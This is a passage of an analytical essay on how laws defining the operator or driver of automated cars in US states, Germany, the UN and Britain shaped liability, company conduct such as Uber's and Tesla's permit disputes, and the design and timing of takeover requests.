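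A rival bill that year would have made the authorization holder the operator, according to a Texas Legislature analysis, but it died before a final vote (LegiScan, *TX SB2425*, 2025). The state's motor vehicle department gives police a different definition from the one in the statute. Its information sheet, TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), describes the operator as the entity or person who causes the system to engage, which is close to Nevada's 2012 definition. Officers on the roadside probably find a person or company easier to deal with than software.

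### The automated-driving provider

The Uniform Law Commission's 2019 model act gives the role of operator to a company that volunteers for it. To become an "automated-driving provider", a company must have helped substantially to develop a driving system, have submitted a safety report to NHTSA, or be a registered manufacturer of vehicles or equipment. It then declares to the state that it can take on the responsibilities and that its cars can obey the rules of the road. An owner can't register a self-driving car unless a provider has designated it, so a car without a provider would be hard to sell.

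The drafters included the three qualifications so that somebody competent would stay responsible for a self-driving car, which they expected to need software updates and technical support throughout its life. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* that the qualifications needlessly limit who can own and manage fleets. Washington State's legislature has considered adopting the act, according to the state House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis*.

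The act's definition of automated operation affects interface design because the operation ends only when a human ends it, through a command or another deliberate act. If the system stops working, the provider remains the legal driver until somebody takes over, so a provider can't avoid being the legal driver by having the system switch itself off just before an impact. The drafters comment that if a person grabs the wheel to avoid a crash the system was about to cause, automated operation may count as continuing until the danger has passed. The act requires no switch or alert, and for cars designed only for automated driving it waives state equipment rules that serve only a human driver.

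### The rules side by side

| Rule | Operator or driver while the system drives | Purpose | What the interface had to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2012 | Whoever engages the car, present or not | Self-driving car rules and traffic law | Accessible switch, indicator, failure alert; takeover, or leaving traffic and stopping |
| Florida, 2012 | Whoever engages the system, present or not | Traffic code | Accessible switch, indicator, failure alert |
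| California, 2012 | Person in the driver's seat; if it is empty, whoever engages the system | Self-driving car rules | Accessible switch, indicator, failure alert; takeover or complete stop |
| NHTSA letter, 2016 | The system, for Google's design | Federal vehicle standards | Rules on foot brakes and hand controls still applied |
| Michigan, 2016 | The system | Compliance with traffic law | Nothing in the definition itself |
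| Nevada, 2017 | Whoever engages the system; at Levels 4 and 5, not a natural person unless the owner | Traffic law | Switch, indicator and alert at Level 3; minimal risk condition at Levels 4 and 5 |
| Tennessee, 2018 code | The system, if used reasonably and as instructed | Traffic law and the owner's liability for injuries | No equipment in the liability section, but instructions and warnings count |
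| Texas, 2017 | Owner of the driving system | Compliance with traffic law only | Recording device |
| Florida, since 2019 | The system | Traffic code | Alert, then takeover or minimal risk condition; at full automation, minimal risk condition |
| Uniform Act, 2019 | The automated-driving provider | Vehicle code | No switch or alert |
| Texas, 2025 | The system; the owner or authorization holder gets the citation | Traffic law, among other purposes | Recording device and minimal risk condition at Levels 4 and 5 |

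### The empty car at the red light

The 2012 rules in Nevada, Florida and California all made a woman who sent her empty car across town its operator when it ran a red light. Nevada let her send the car only if its certificate allowed operation with nobody aboard, and Florida required her to have a driving licence. California had to approve the manufacturer's application before the car could go out.

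Nevada's 2017 rule still makes her the driver, because she owns the car and engaged it. If the friend had summoned the car with his own phone, neither of them would be the driver on a literal reading, because he doesn't own it and she didn't engage it. But the legislature's summary of the bill describes the driver simply as the owner, which would give her the ticket. The exclusion doesn't help a company that engages its own robotaxi, because it covers only natural persons.

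Under Michigan law and Florida's current law, the system was the operator when the car ran the light, but the definitions don't settle who pays. The same is true in Tennessee, provided she followed the instructions. She could lose that protection if she sent the car out in heavy rain against the manual's instructions. Under Texas's 2017 wording, whether she was the operator depended on who owned the driving system. Today she would get the citation in Texas, while under the model act the provider would get it. The federal letter doesn't affect the ticket because it concerns only how manufacturers build the car.

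None of the interface requirements would have helped her prevent the violation, because they don't give her a view of the road and the alert doesn't cover mistakes the system fails to notice. Fining her might affect which car she buys or whether she sends it out again, but it can't make her drive more carefully. Fining the provider penalizes a company that can change the software.

### How much product liability the texts leave in place

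During Nevada's first rulemaking, carmakers asked the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles to protect them from liability if somebody else fitted self-driving technology to their cars. The department refused, saying that the outcome of each product liability case would depend on its facts, "not the regulations". By contrast, Florida's 2012 act gives the original manufacturer a defence against claims over defects caused by a third party's conversion, but not over defects that were there from the start.

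Nevada's legislature added a similar protection in 2013 and in 2017 extended it to developers whose driving systems are modified without authorization. Michigan makes mechanics liable for modifying a self-driving car without the manufacturer's consent, unless they follow the manufacturer's specifications, according to the Transportation Policy Research Center (2021). The District of Columbia has also legislated on maintenance or liability, according to the centre's later slides. These clauses determine which company is responsible for a faulty part, but they don't protect a developer from claims over its own unmodified system.

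The operator definitions mostly don't settle who is liable for injuries. California's section has no clause limiting product liability, and it requires manufacturers to show $5 million in insurance or similar security. The model act and Tennessee's act both keep remedies under other law, and Tennessee's expressly preserves product liability. But Tennessee's definition also applies when a court decides whether the owner is liable for injuries. An owner who followed the instructions can argue that the system was driving, which gives an injured moped rider more reason to sue the manufacturer. That defence is weaker if the owner ignored a warning, so the manufacturer has another reason to add warnings and record them.

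## Did companies design their cars to stay outside the definitions?

An operator definition applies only to cars that the law counts as autonomous, and both Nevada and California excluded driver assistance. Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), which first defined an operator in that state, excluded systems such as emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and help in traffic jams, unless the car could do all the driving without a person's active control or continuous monitoring. Nevada's legislature wrote a similar exclusion into statute in 2013. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.025* (2014), the systems count in combination, so a carmaker can't build a self-driving car out of cruise control and lane keeping and then claim the exclusion for each part.

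California's first testing rules, which Autoblog (2014) reprinted, used almost the same test. A car was autonomous if its technology could drive it without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". A car that steers, brakes and makes every turn on a trip across town therefore falls outside the definition if somebody has to watch it. The word "could" is less clear when applied to a prototype that might cross town unwatched but might also hit somebody. A regulator can say that the prototype is capable of driving without monitoring, and its developer can reply that it would be unsafe to let it.

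Staying outside the definitions saved companies money and paperwork. To test self-driving cars in Nevada in 2012, a company had to post a bond or cash deposit of $1 million for up to five cars and $3 million for more than ten. It also needed state approval for each test area and had to report any accident or traffic citation within ten business days. None of these rules applied to driver assistance. In California, companies with a testing permit had to report accidents and disengagements. A company might therefore keep a supervising human in the design partly to avoid needing a permit.

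### Uber in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with a trained person aboard to take over. The same day, Brian Soublet, chief counsel of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, wrote to Uber that the launch was illegal only because the company lacked a testing permit, according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*.

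Uber refused to apply for a permit. Two days later its head of self-driving, Levandowski, explained why to reporters in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*. He said the permit rules cover autonomous vehicles, defined as those that can drive without a person's control or monitoring. Uber's cars had "very real limitations" and needed monitoring at all times, so he argued that they weren't autonomous and didn't need a permit. He added that they worked the same way as cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which thousands of Californians were already driving without a permit, and that Uber had asked the department what the difference was and received no answer. He denied that the company was exploiting a loophole.

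The first part of this argument would put nearly all tests outside California's testing rules, even though those rules required a driver in the seat. Companies put monitors in test cars because the cars aren't ready to drive alone. At least 23 other companies, including Google, Ford and Tesla itself, had accepted the permit by March 2017, according to Fortune (2017).

The comparison with Autopilot is harder to answer. Uber's car and a car running Autopilot both needed a person to watch them. The difference was that Uber was trying to build a car that would eventually not need that person, but the definition did not mention a company's goals.

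That week, a camera caught one of the Volvos running a red light. CalWatchdog's *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (2016) reported that the human tester was blamed. Blaming the tester matched Uber's legal position, since the person at the wheel of a car with driver assistance is its driver and gets the ticket.

The department then revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*, and Uber stopped the service a week after starting it. By March it was preparing to apply for the permit.

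Uber withdrew, so no court tested its reading of the definition, but the department rewrote the text anyway. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) describes a new definition, under which a test car drives itself but needs constant supervision from a test driver or a remote operator. Uber's Volvos fit that description. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also classified a car the same way whether or not the manufacturer's employee, contractor or designee was monitoring it. However, the rules still excluded driver assistance, and a customer watching her own car is not obviously the manufacturer's employee, contractor or designee.

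### Tesla's letters to the regulator

By late 2020 Tesla was testing a city-driving feature, part of its Full Self-Driving option, with selected customers. The department had been asking about the technology for a year and had reminded Tesla that it had no permit to deploy autonomous vehicles. PlainSite, a legal transparency website, later obtained the correspondence.

In a November letter, Tesla said the software could not recognize or respond to a range of things, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In a December letter signed by a Tesla lawyer and quoted by The Deep Dive, the company said it did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [driving task] to the system", and that even the final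 release would remain at SAE Level 2. Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV That The Full Self-Driving Beta Will Never* reproduces a passage in which Tesla also told the California DMV that the feature did not make a car autonomous under the department's own definition.

But Tesla charged $10,000 for the option, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling investors that it would turn customers' cars into robotaxis. The department asked about this on a call in March 2021. According to its memo, quoted by Insurance Journal (2021), Tesla said that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement when he spoke of Level 5, and that the company was "still firmly in L2".

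A company that wants to avoid a permit has a reason to play down its product. Still, the November list is specific and undercut Tesla's marketing, so it is probably a fair account of what the software couldn't do. In the December letter, Tesla went further and said it expected the driver to remain responsible in the final release. Immature technology explains why a driver had to watch the car in 2020, but it doesn't fully explain that expectation. The letter is the best evidence in the correspondence that Tesla planned to keep the finished product within the driver-assistance category, although the lawyer may have been looking only a year or two ahead.

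The department accepted Tesla's classification at first. In December 2021 Gonzalez, the chair of the state Senate's transport committee, asked it for an assessment in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing* (2021), after seeing videos in which only the driver's quick reaction seemed to prevent a collision. The department was "revisiting" its opinion the following month, the journalist Hawkins reported. Its later case against Tesla concerned the product's name. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the department adopted a judge's conclusion that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, but itself described the features as driver assistance.

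### California's 2026 definition

Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that the department adopted new rules in April 2026. The rules address Uber's comparison directly. The marked-up draft, California DMV (2025), strikes out the exclusion for driver assistance, and the final text defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. Two cars that need the same supervision can now fall into different categories if only one developer intends to remove the supervisor.

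Whether a person monitors a test car and takes over when necessary no longer matters to the definition, whoever employs that person. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) defined a test car as one "operated solely by the manufacturer" for testing. The final text drops that phrase, so the department could argue that a customer trying out unfinished software is driving a test car.

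Because the rule depends on a manufacturer's goals, the California DMV needs evidence of them. It may use any relevant information to classify a car. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department added examples after the first draft to make this clearer: the manufacturer's own demonstrations, reports from other regulators, and media sources. If Tesla's lawyers sent the same letters today, the department could weigh Musk's public promises against them.

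Uber's argument is weaker under these rules, but a company could still make it. A department can't amend a statute, and the statute, as reproduced in a bill by the California Legislature (2025), still defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive without a person's control or monitoring. The regulation also leaves room for the argument. In the 2025 draft, the words about goals applied to driving without monitoring. In the version that California DMV adopted, the definition first requires that a car be capable of operating without monitoring, and mentions goals only in the next sentence, which is about SAE levels. A company could argue that a prototype doesn't meet the first requirement, whatever its developer's goals are.

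The change reduces the legal benefit of designing a car to need supervision. It also gives companies a reason to say less about their plans, which would change their press releases without changing the cars.

### Where Tesla's robotaxi monitors sat

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, who had a finger on a kill switch, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves 'Robotaxi' safety monitor from passenger to driver's seat*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla put its monitors in the driver's seat from the start, according to Teslarati. Tesla therefore used two control interfaces. Monitors could stop the car in both places but could steer it only in California.

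The rules in Texas and California differed in the same way. Texas did not yet require a permit, and techyes reports safety researcher Philip Koopman's view that removing the driver was "entirely up to the companies". California requires a driver in the driver's seat of a test car unless the company has a separate permit for driverless testing. A company that classes its service as driver assistance also needs an employee in that seat, because the employee is then the driver. This classification also has a commercial advantage, because California doesn't let companies charge passengers for rides in test cars.

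This is close to the comparison between states that would count as evidence of legal influence. It supports the idea that California's rules determined the choice of seat there, although Teslarati attributes that explanation to speculation among Tesla enthusiasts, not to the company. Texas law does not explain the use of the passenger seat in Austin, because it allowed either seat. According to Electrek, Tesla chose the passenger seat because it wanted the cars to look driverless.

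In September 2025 Tesla moved the Austin monitors to the driver's seat. Burnett's *Tesla moves its robotaxi monitors to the driver's seat* reports that the company attributed the move to the service's expansion onto highways, and notes that S.B. 2807, the Texas law requiring state authorization for driverless services, took effect on 1 September. Gizmodo reported that state lawmakers had asked Tesla to wait for that law before launching, and that Tesla's ride-hailing permit did not allow driverless operation. CBT News' *Texas clears Tesla for statewide robotaxi ride-hailing* reported instead that Tesla could run cars with or without safety drivers.

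The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new Texas law may have made Tesla more cautious but had not yet forced it to put anyone in the driver's seat. The state's authorization rules took effect only on 28 May 2026, when Tesla registered 42 vehicles and Waymo 577, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). Tesla's own explanation is also plausible, because a person who can only stop the car is little help at highway speed.

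### Conditional automation

Conditional automation (SAE Level 3) is awkward for manufacturers. The company can no longer blame a crash on a driver who wasn't watching, so its share of the losses goes up, and the car needs a permit or special approval. But safety depends partly on a person who may be watching a film when the takeover request comes.

Audi was the first to try to offer Level 3 automation. It announced Traffic Jam Pilot for its A8 saloon in 2017, after Germany had passed a law allowing drivers to hand over control. The system was meant for divided highways at up to 60 km/h, but Audi abandoned it in April 2020. Its head of development said that no legal framework for Level 3 existed and that no country could approve such a function for a production car, according to Automotive News Europe's *Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy* (2020). The article adds that liability for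 an accident would have passed from the driver to the manufacturer while the system was driving. In a statement quoted in Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020), Audi also mentioned development costs, expected demand and the age of the model.

Mercedes-Benz and BMW did get approval for Level 3 systems. Mercedes sold Drive Pilot in Germany, where it eventually worked at up to 95 km/h, and in California and Nevada, where it worked at up to 40 mph. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in its 7 Series in March 2024. It worked at up to 60 km/h, but not in construction zones, in rain or below 3°C, and cost €5,110 in Germany, according to BMWBlog. By early 2026 both companies had decided to leave Level 3 out of the facelifted versions of the cars that had offered it. They had been the only two companies offering it in Germany, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

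BMW's head of development blamed demand too low to make a profit. Movemnt reports that a spokesperson also mentioned the cost of the system, its validation and "regulatory monitoring". In comments to WardsAuto, Mercedes blamed the difficulty of certifying a system state by state in America and the system's limited value to customers. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, few buyers would pay several thousand euros for something so restricted.

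Both companies replaced Level 3 with driver assistance that does more of the driving but requires the driver to watch all of it. Mercedes's new system can take the car through a city from start to destination, with the driver responsible throughout. BMW's costs €1,450 on the iX3, less than a third of the price of Personal Pilot.

The liability argument predicts that outcome, but the operator definitions probably did little to cause it. In California and Nevada, the only American states where Mercedes sold Drive Pilot, the traffic rules still made the person in the car the operator or driver at Level 3. Certification was a legal burden, but Mercedes also dropped Drive Pilot from the new S-Class in Germany, where it did not face separate state rules. Cost and demand are explanations that apply in both countries.

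Part of the cost comes from engineering that a car needs if its driver isn't watching, regardless of the law. For a future Level 3 version of its new system, Mercedes would mainly have to add backup steering, braking and power, which WardsAuto lists as missing. Limited technology also helps explain the weak demand, since buyers were unimpressed by a system that worked only in slow traffic and good weather. Still, S&P Global (2026) concludes that early Level 3 systems worked technically and failed commercially, but TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the problem of handing control back to the driver.

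The companies' explanations deserve some caution, because weak demand is easier to announce than a wish to avoid liability. Stellantis, which shelved its Level 3 project in 2025, gave similar reasons, citing cost, complex validation and limited interest. Some carmakers are still pursuing Level 3. Mercedes is working on a version for speeds of up to 81 mph, and General Motors still plans to offer eyes-off driving in a Cadillac in 2028.

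### Was the technology simply not ready?

Uber and Tesla both kept a person watching the car, and the obvious explanation is that the car needed one. Uber had been running its cars in Pittsburgh since September 2016, according to Fortune (2016), and Levandowski said it supervised them there the same way it did in California. California's definition can't explain the monitors in Pennsylvania, so Uber seems to have designed its cars first and found the legal argument afterwards. In 2018, an Uber test car with a monitor aboard hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, which also makes it hard to believe that the monitors were there for legal reasons.

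Texas provides a similar comparison for Tesla, because from 2017 until May 2026 a company needed no state authorization to run a car there without a driver. If California's permit had been the main reason Tesla stayed at Level 2, the company could have sold an unsupervised version in Texas. It did not, and when it left the driver's seat empty in Austin in 2025, it kept an employee in the next seat. Product liability might also have held Tesla back in both states, but that risk doesn't depend on how a traffic code defines an autonomous car.

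Tesla then began removing the monitors while Texas was tightening its rules. Its service reached parts of Dallas and Houston without supervision in April 2026, according to TeslaMagz. Tesla later reported a million unsupervised miles, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'*. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reported that Tesla cars without a steering wheel or pedals were in service in some American cities by November. A company that kept supervisors mainly to stay outside the rules would have had more reason to keep them as the rules got stricter.

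The December 2020 letter still doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Tesla's lawyer told California regulators that the finished city-driving feature would leave the driver responsible, while its chief executive was promising cars that wouldn't need a driver. An engineering plan from that year might show whether Tesla had chosen Level 2 for the final release or just expected not to get past it. Tesla's letters can't settle this, because it wrote them for the agency that would decide whether it needed a permit.

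## How did the law shape the request to take over?

In 2017 the German parliament added sections 1a and 1b to the Road Traffic Act to cover conditional automation (SAE Level 3). According to the German federal government's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), a driver who looked away while the car drove could otherwise be charged with negligence after a crash, as drivers who look away while using driver assistance still can.

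### A driver who may look away

The amendments kept the person as the driver. Under section 1a(4), anyone who activates the system and uses it to control the car is a driver, even while not steering by hand (Haufe's *§§ 1*, a legal publisher's copy of the statute). Nevada's 2012 rule also gave the legal role to the person who engages the car, but the German law is more explicit about what that person may do while the system is active.

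Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls. But the driver must stay alert enough to resume control immediately if the system requests it, or if the driver notices, or ought to notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. "Immediately" means without culpable delay, which has to be judged case by case.

The driver's duty to take over usually begins with the warning, so section 1a sets requirements for it. The system must detect when a person needs to drive and alert the driver early enough to take over, using a signal the driver can see, hear, feel or otherwise perceive. A small dashboard light would be unlikely to be enough for a driver reading a book. The system must also alert the driver to any use that conflicts with the manufacturer's description.

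The statute doesn't specify how many seconds' warning a driver must get. When it was still a bill, Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that it didn't define a "timely" request. But parliament had little room to add a number, because EU law governs how manufacturers build cars. The government acknowledges in its report that Germany can't set its own technical rules for cars.

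The missing number matters most to the driver. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that German law presumes the driver to be at fault for a crash unless the driver proves otherwise. A driver who took over late therefore has to show that the delay was reasonable, and the recording that German law requires may help. Victims are better protected, because the vehicle's keeper is liable even when not at fault and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

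The duty to notice obvious circumstances also gives manufacturers an argument when the car fails to request a takeover. If the car drifts out of its lane and other drivers sound their horns, the manufacturer can say that the driver should have reacted even without a request. The strength of that argument depends on what a court thinks a person absorbed in a film should notice.

### From German law to a UN regulation

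The number of seconds drivers get to take over comes from Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems for motorways and similar roads, which the United Nations forum for common vehicle standards adopted in June 2020. According to the Bundesregierung report, Japan and Germany led the drafting, partly in light of section 1a, and the takeover procedure is based mainly on advice from BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute.

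This is fairly good evidence that a legal definition influenced an interface. The statute came first, the German government then helped write the technical rule, and manufacturers needed approval under that rule or a special exemption before they could sell a car. By April 2021 no car had been approved under section 1a, and the government suggested that the wait for the regulation might be one reason. However, the government has an interest in presenting its own law as influential.

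The takeover request predates the law. SAE had already described Level 3 in terms of such a request, and German researchers were testing warning times in simulators by 2012. The regulation also requires a Level 3 car to stop if nobody responds, which section 1a does not.

### A takeover, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the detailed sequence for a request to take over. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. Suppose a driver is watching a film on the car's built-in screen while travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway.

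The timing of the request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, depends on the reason for it. If the car knows about the event in advance, such as the driver's exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. It can't normally begin that stop until 10 seconds after the request, and it should then brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the distance is

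36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 metres

So the request has to come at least 524 metres before the exit if the car holds its speed during the warning. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives about 201 metres.

The driver has 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over, but the car may reach the hazard much sooner. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen off a truck, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. A car approved for 130 km/h has to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. The regulation therefore requires the car to handle the obstacle itself. It must keep driving throughout the warning and, if necessary, stop for a blocked lane.

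The warning starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. The display must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel. The regulation also requires the car to suspend entertainment on its own screens, so a film playing there has to stop, but one on the driver's phone would continue. Within 4 seconds, or 144 metres, the car must add a physical warning, such as a vibration or a brief tug of the brakes, and intensify the alert until the request ends.

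The driver can respond by steering firmly enough to override the system, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The driver can also use the off switch, but the car must then make sure that the driver has control of the steering. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is enough, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel doesn't switch the system off. Once the system is off, the car can't automatically switch to a driver-assistance mode that keeps steering, so the driver gets the whole driving task back at once.

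If the driver still hasn't responded after 10 seconds, the car may begin what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. After a severe failure, it may begin immediately. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in the safest place it can reach. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, though it may still have to stop in its own lane. The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre. After the stop, the car can't move off without manual input, and the driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

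These rules apply to the car, while national law sets the driver's duties. A German driver who finishes a page of a novel before taking over after nine seconds has met the car's deadline but may still have broken section 1b.

The Bundesregierung report shows that the original version of Regulation 157, which applied up to 60 km/h, already contained the 10-second minimum. Raising the speed limit to 130 km/h more than doubled the distance covered in that time, from 167 to 361 metres, but the drafters kept the 10 seconds. The details may have changed again, since a paper from the Council of the EU lists the regulation among those the UN forum might amend in June 2026.

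### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. In an earlier analysis it cites, of 520 takeover cases from the literature, mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In another dataset, of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

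| Time after the request | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s (average, manufacturers' data) | 19 m | 41 m |
| 2.72 s (average, published studies) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 4 s (latest escalation) | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s (earliest ordinary stop) | 167 m | 361 m |
| 19.79 s (slowest study mean) | 330 m | 715 m |

By these figures, 10 seconds is ample for a typical driver. But some responses are much slower, so Liang and colleagues warn against designing for the average. Response times vary with traffic, age and what the driver was doing. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds, and older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds.

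The first deliberate input also comes before the driver fully understands the traffic. The German government's report describes road tests in a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden person drives so that the car seems automated. Drivers didn't adequately check their mirrors or look over their shoulders before or during the takeover. They took over faster in denser traffic but tended to steer less steadily. A driver who holds the wheel and looks ahead can therefore satisfy Regulation 157 without knowing that a motorcycle is alongside.

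The 10 seconds may have come from earlier simulator studies in the same report. In 2012, Damböck and colleagues found that drivers given 8 seconds' notice performed about as well on average as people who had been driving all along. Some still made mistakes, so the researchers recommended a safety margin. A year later, Petermann-Stock and colleagues recommended 8 to 10 seconds for takeovers that the car can plan. The regulation's minimum is at the top of that range.

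In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hazard or the driver's distraction affects a takeover more. Each participant faced two hazards in a driving simulator, a moving pedestrian and a crash blocking the road. They faced them with no other task, while having a conversation, and while doing a memory task. The hazard had a larger effect than the secondary tasks. Takeover manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian than with the crash.

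If that holds on real roads, a fixed number of seconds will be more than enough for some events and too few for others, even for the same driver. But the experiment concerned cars whose drivers are supposed to keep monitoring, and neither distraction required them to look away from the road. The results therefore apply less to a German driver who is lawfully watching a film.

A more general weakness of simulators is that nobody can get hurt in one, and participants may expect something to happen because they know they are in an experiment. Data from real cars isn't necessarily better. The manufacturers' average of 1.14 seconds is less than half the average from published studies, but it probably comes mostly from trained test drivers who were already watching the road, so it would be a poor basis for a rule about customers.

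### Britain's user-in-charge

Unlike German law, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes the person's legal role during the drive. A person becomes the "user-in-charge" when an authorised feature of the right kind is driving and the person is in a position to control the car but isn't doing so. The user-in-charge must still be fit and qualified to drive, and remains responsible for things like insurance and the car's condition, but can't be convicted of an offence that arises from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

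That immunity ends when the person takes control or when the transition period runs out, even if the person is still watching the film. The Act doesn't fix the period in seconds. Before authorising a feature, the government must be satisfied that the period is long enough for the person to prepare and take over, that the car will drive safely and legally in the meantime, and that it can deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. The demand must also be perceptible to anyone who could lawfully be the user-in-charge, which should cover a deaf driver who would miss a chime.

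The British immunity includes nothing like the German duty to notice obvious circumstances. Unless the person takes control, they become criminally responsible for the driving again only if the car issues a demand to take over. A British manufacturer therefore has more reason than a German one to make sure the car issues it. Compensation works separately, through the insurer.

Little of this has been tried. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024 but left ministers to bring most of it into force. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable no private driver in Britain can rely on the immunity yet. The government also said it would bring forward pilots of commercial passenger services to spring 2026, but those pilots don't test the immunity because a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat has no user-in-charge.

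### A period in which the human can't be at fault

The law professor William Widen and the safety researcher Philip Koopman have proposed something similar for injury claims in American states. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) sorts driving into four modes. The human drives in conventional mode, the computer drives in autonomous mode, and the human watches over the computer in supervisory mode. The fourth mode is for testing. Rules for the transitions between modes determine when the human or the computer has primary responsibility for avoiding harm.

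The second part of the proposal in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) is a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver", which is negligent if it drives less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. An injured person could then argue about the driving itself, as in an ordinary crash case, without having to find a defect in the software.

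When the computer hands over to a human, the statute would prevent the human from being found legally careless during part of the transition. This protection covers contributory negligence and comparative fault, the doctrines that reduce or block a claim, or divide the damages, because someone else was careless too. After the protected part, the human can be at fault again. In supervisory mode, where responsibility is shared, the car needs effective driver monitoring, and the person has to intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know that they should.

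The words "as a matter of law" would keep the question away from a jury. A jury with the instincts that Beckers and colleagues found could blame a distracted driver who had two seconds to react, but the proposed rule would prevent that if those two seconds fell within the protected part.

A driver might take the wheel six seconds after a request and hit a motorcyclist she hasn't seen. A German court would presume she was at fault unless she showed that she had acted with reasonable care. In Britain, her immunity would have ended when she took control, so responding quickly would have shortened her protection. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, the manufacturer couldn't blame her for a crash during the protected part of the transition, so she would have less reason to delay taking the wheel.

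The motoring federation FIA takes a similar view of the period before the handover. In June 2026 the UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). FIA argued in its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while the system is driving. It also wanted regulators to make the role of the "fallback user" clear and consistent across their rules.

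### Would a protected period lengthen the warning?

A protected period makes the developer bear more of the losses from crashes soon after a request to take over. How this affects the warning depends on how the developer's share changes when the period ends.

Suppose the law protects the driver for 10 seconds, and the developer bears 90% of the loss from a crash within that time and 30% from a later one. Suppose also that the system can't drive on safely once the warning ends, so crashes tend to happen at that point. The figures are invented, and amounts are per car per year.

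| Length of warning | Expected loss from failed takeovers | Developer's part, with protection | Developer's part, without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | $50 | $45 | $15 |
| 10 seconds | $20 | $6 | $6 |
| 15 seconds | $10 | $3 | $3 |

Lengthening the warning from 6 to 10 seconds saves the developer $39 with the protected period but only $9 without it. If the change costs $12, the developer makes it only because of the protected period. Going from 10 to 15 seconds prevents another $10 of losses but saves the developer only $3 under either rule. If that change costs $5, the developer won't make it, even though society would benefit.

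In this example, a fixed period raises the warning to the minimum but gives the developer no new reason to exceed it. The developer's existing reason weakens only if juries start to treat 10 seconds as proof that the driver had enough time. The developer's share of later crashes might then fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and the extra five seconds would save it only $1.

The example matters less for a car that can stop by itself, as Regulation 157 requires. If nobody responds, such a car keeps control until it has stopped, so a longer warning prevents fewer crashes. The remaining danger comes from hurried takeovers and from cars that stop on a motorway. The regulation also already requires 10 seconds' warning, so a protected period of the same length would add little. A protected period could do more in American states, because the 2012 rules in Nevada, Florida and California required an alert but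 didn't set how long before the handover it had to come.

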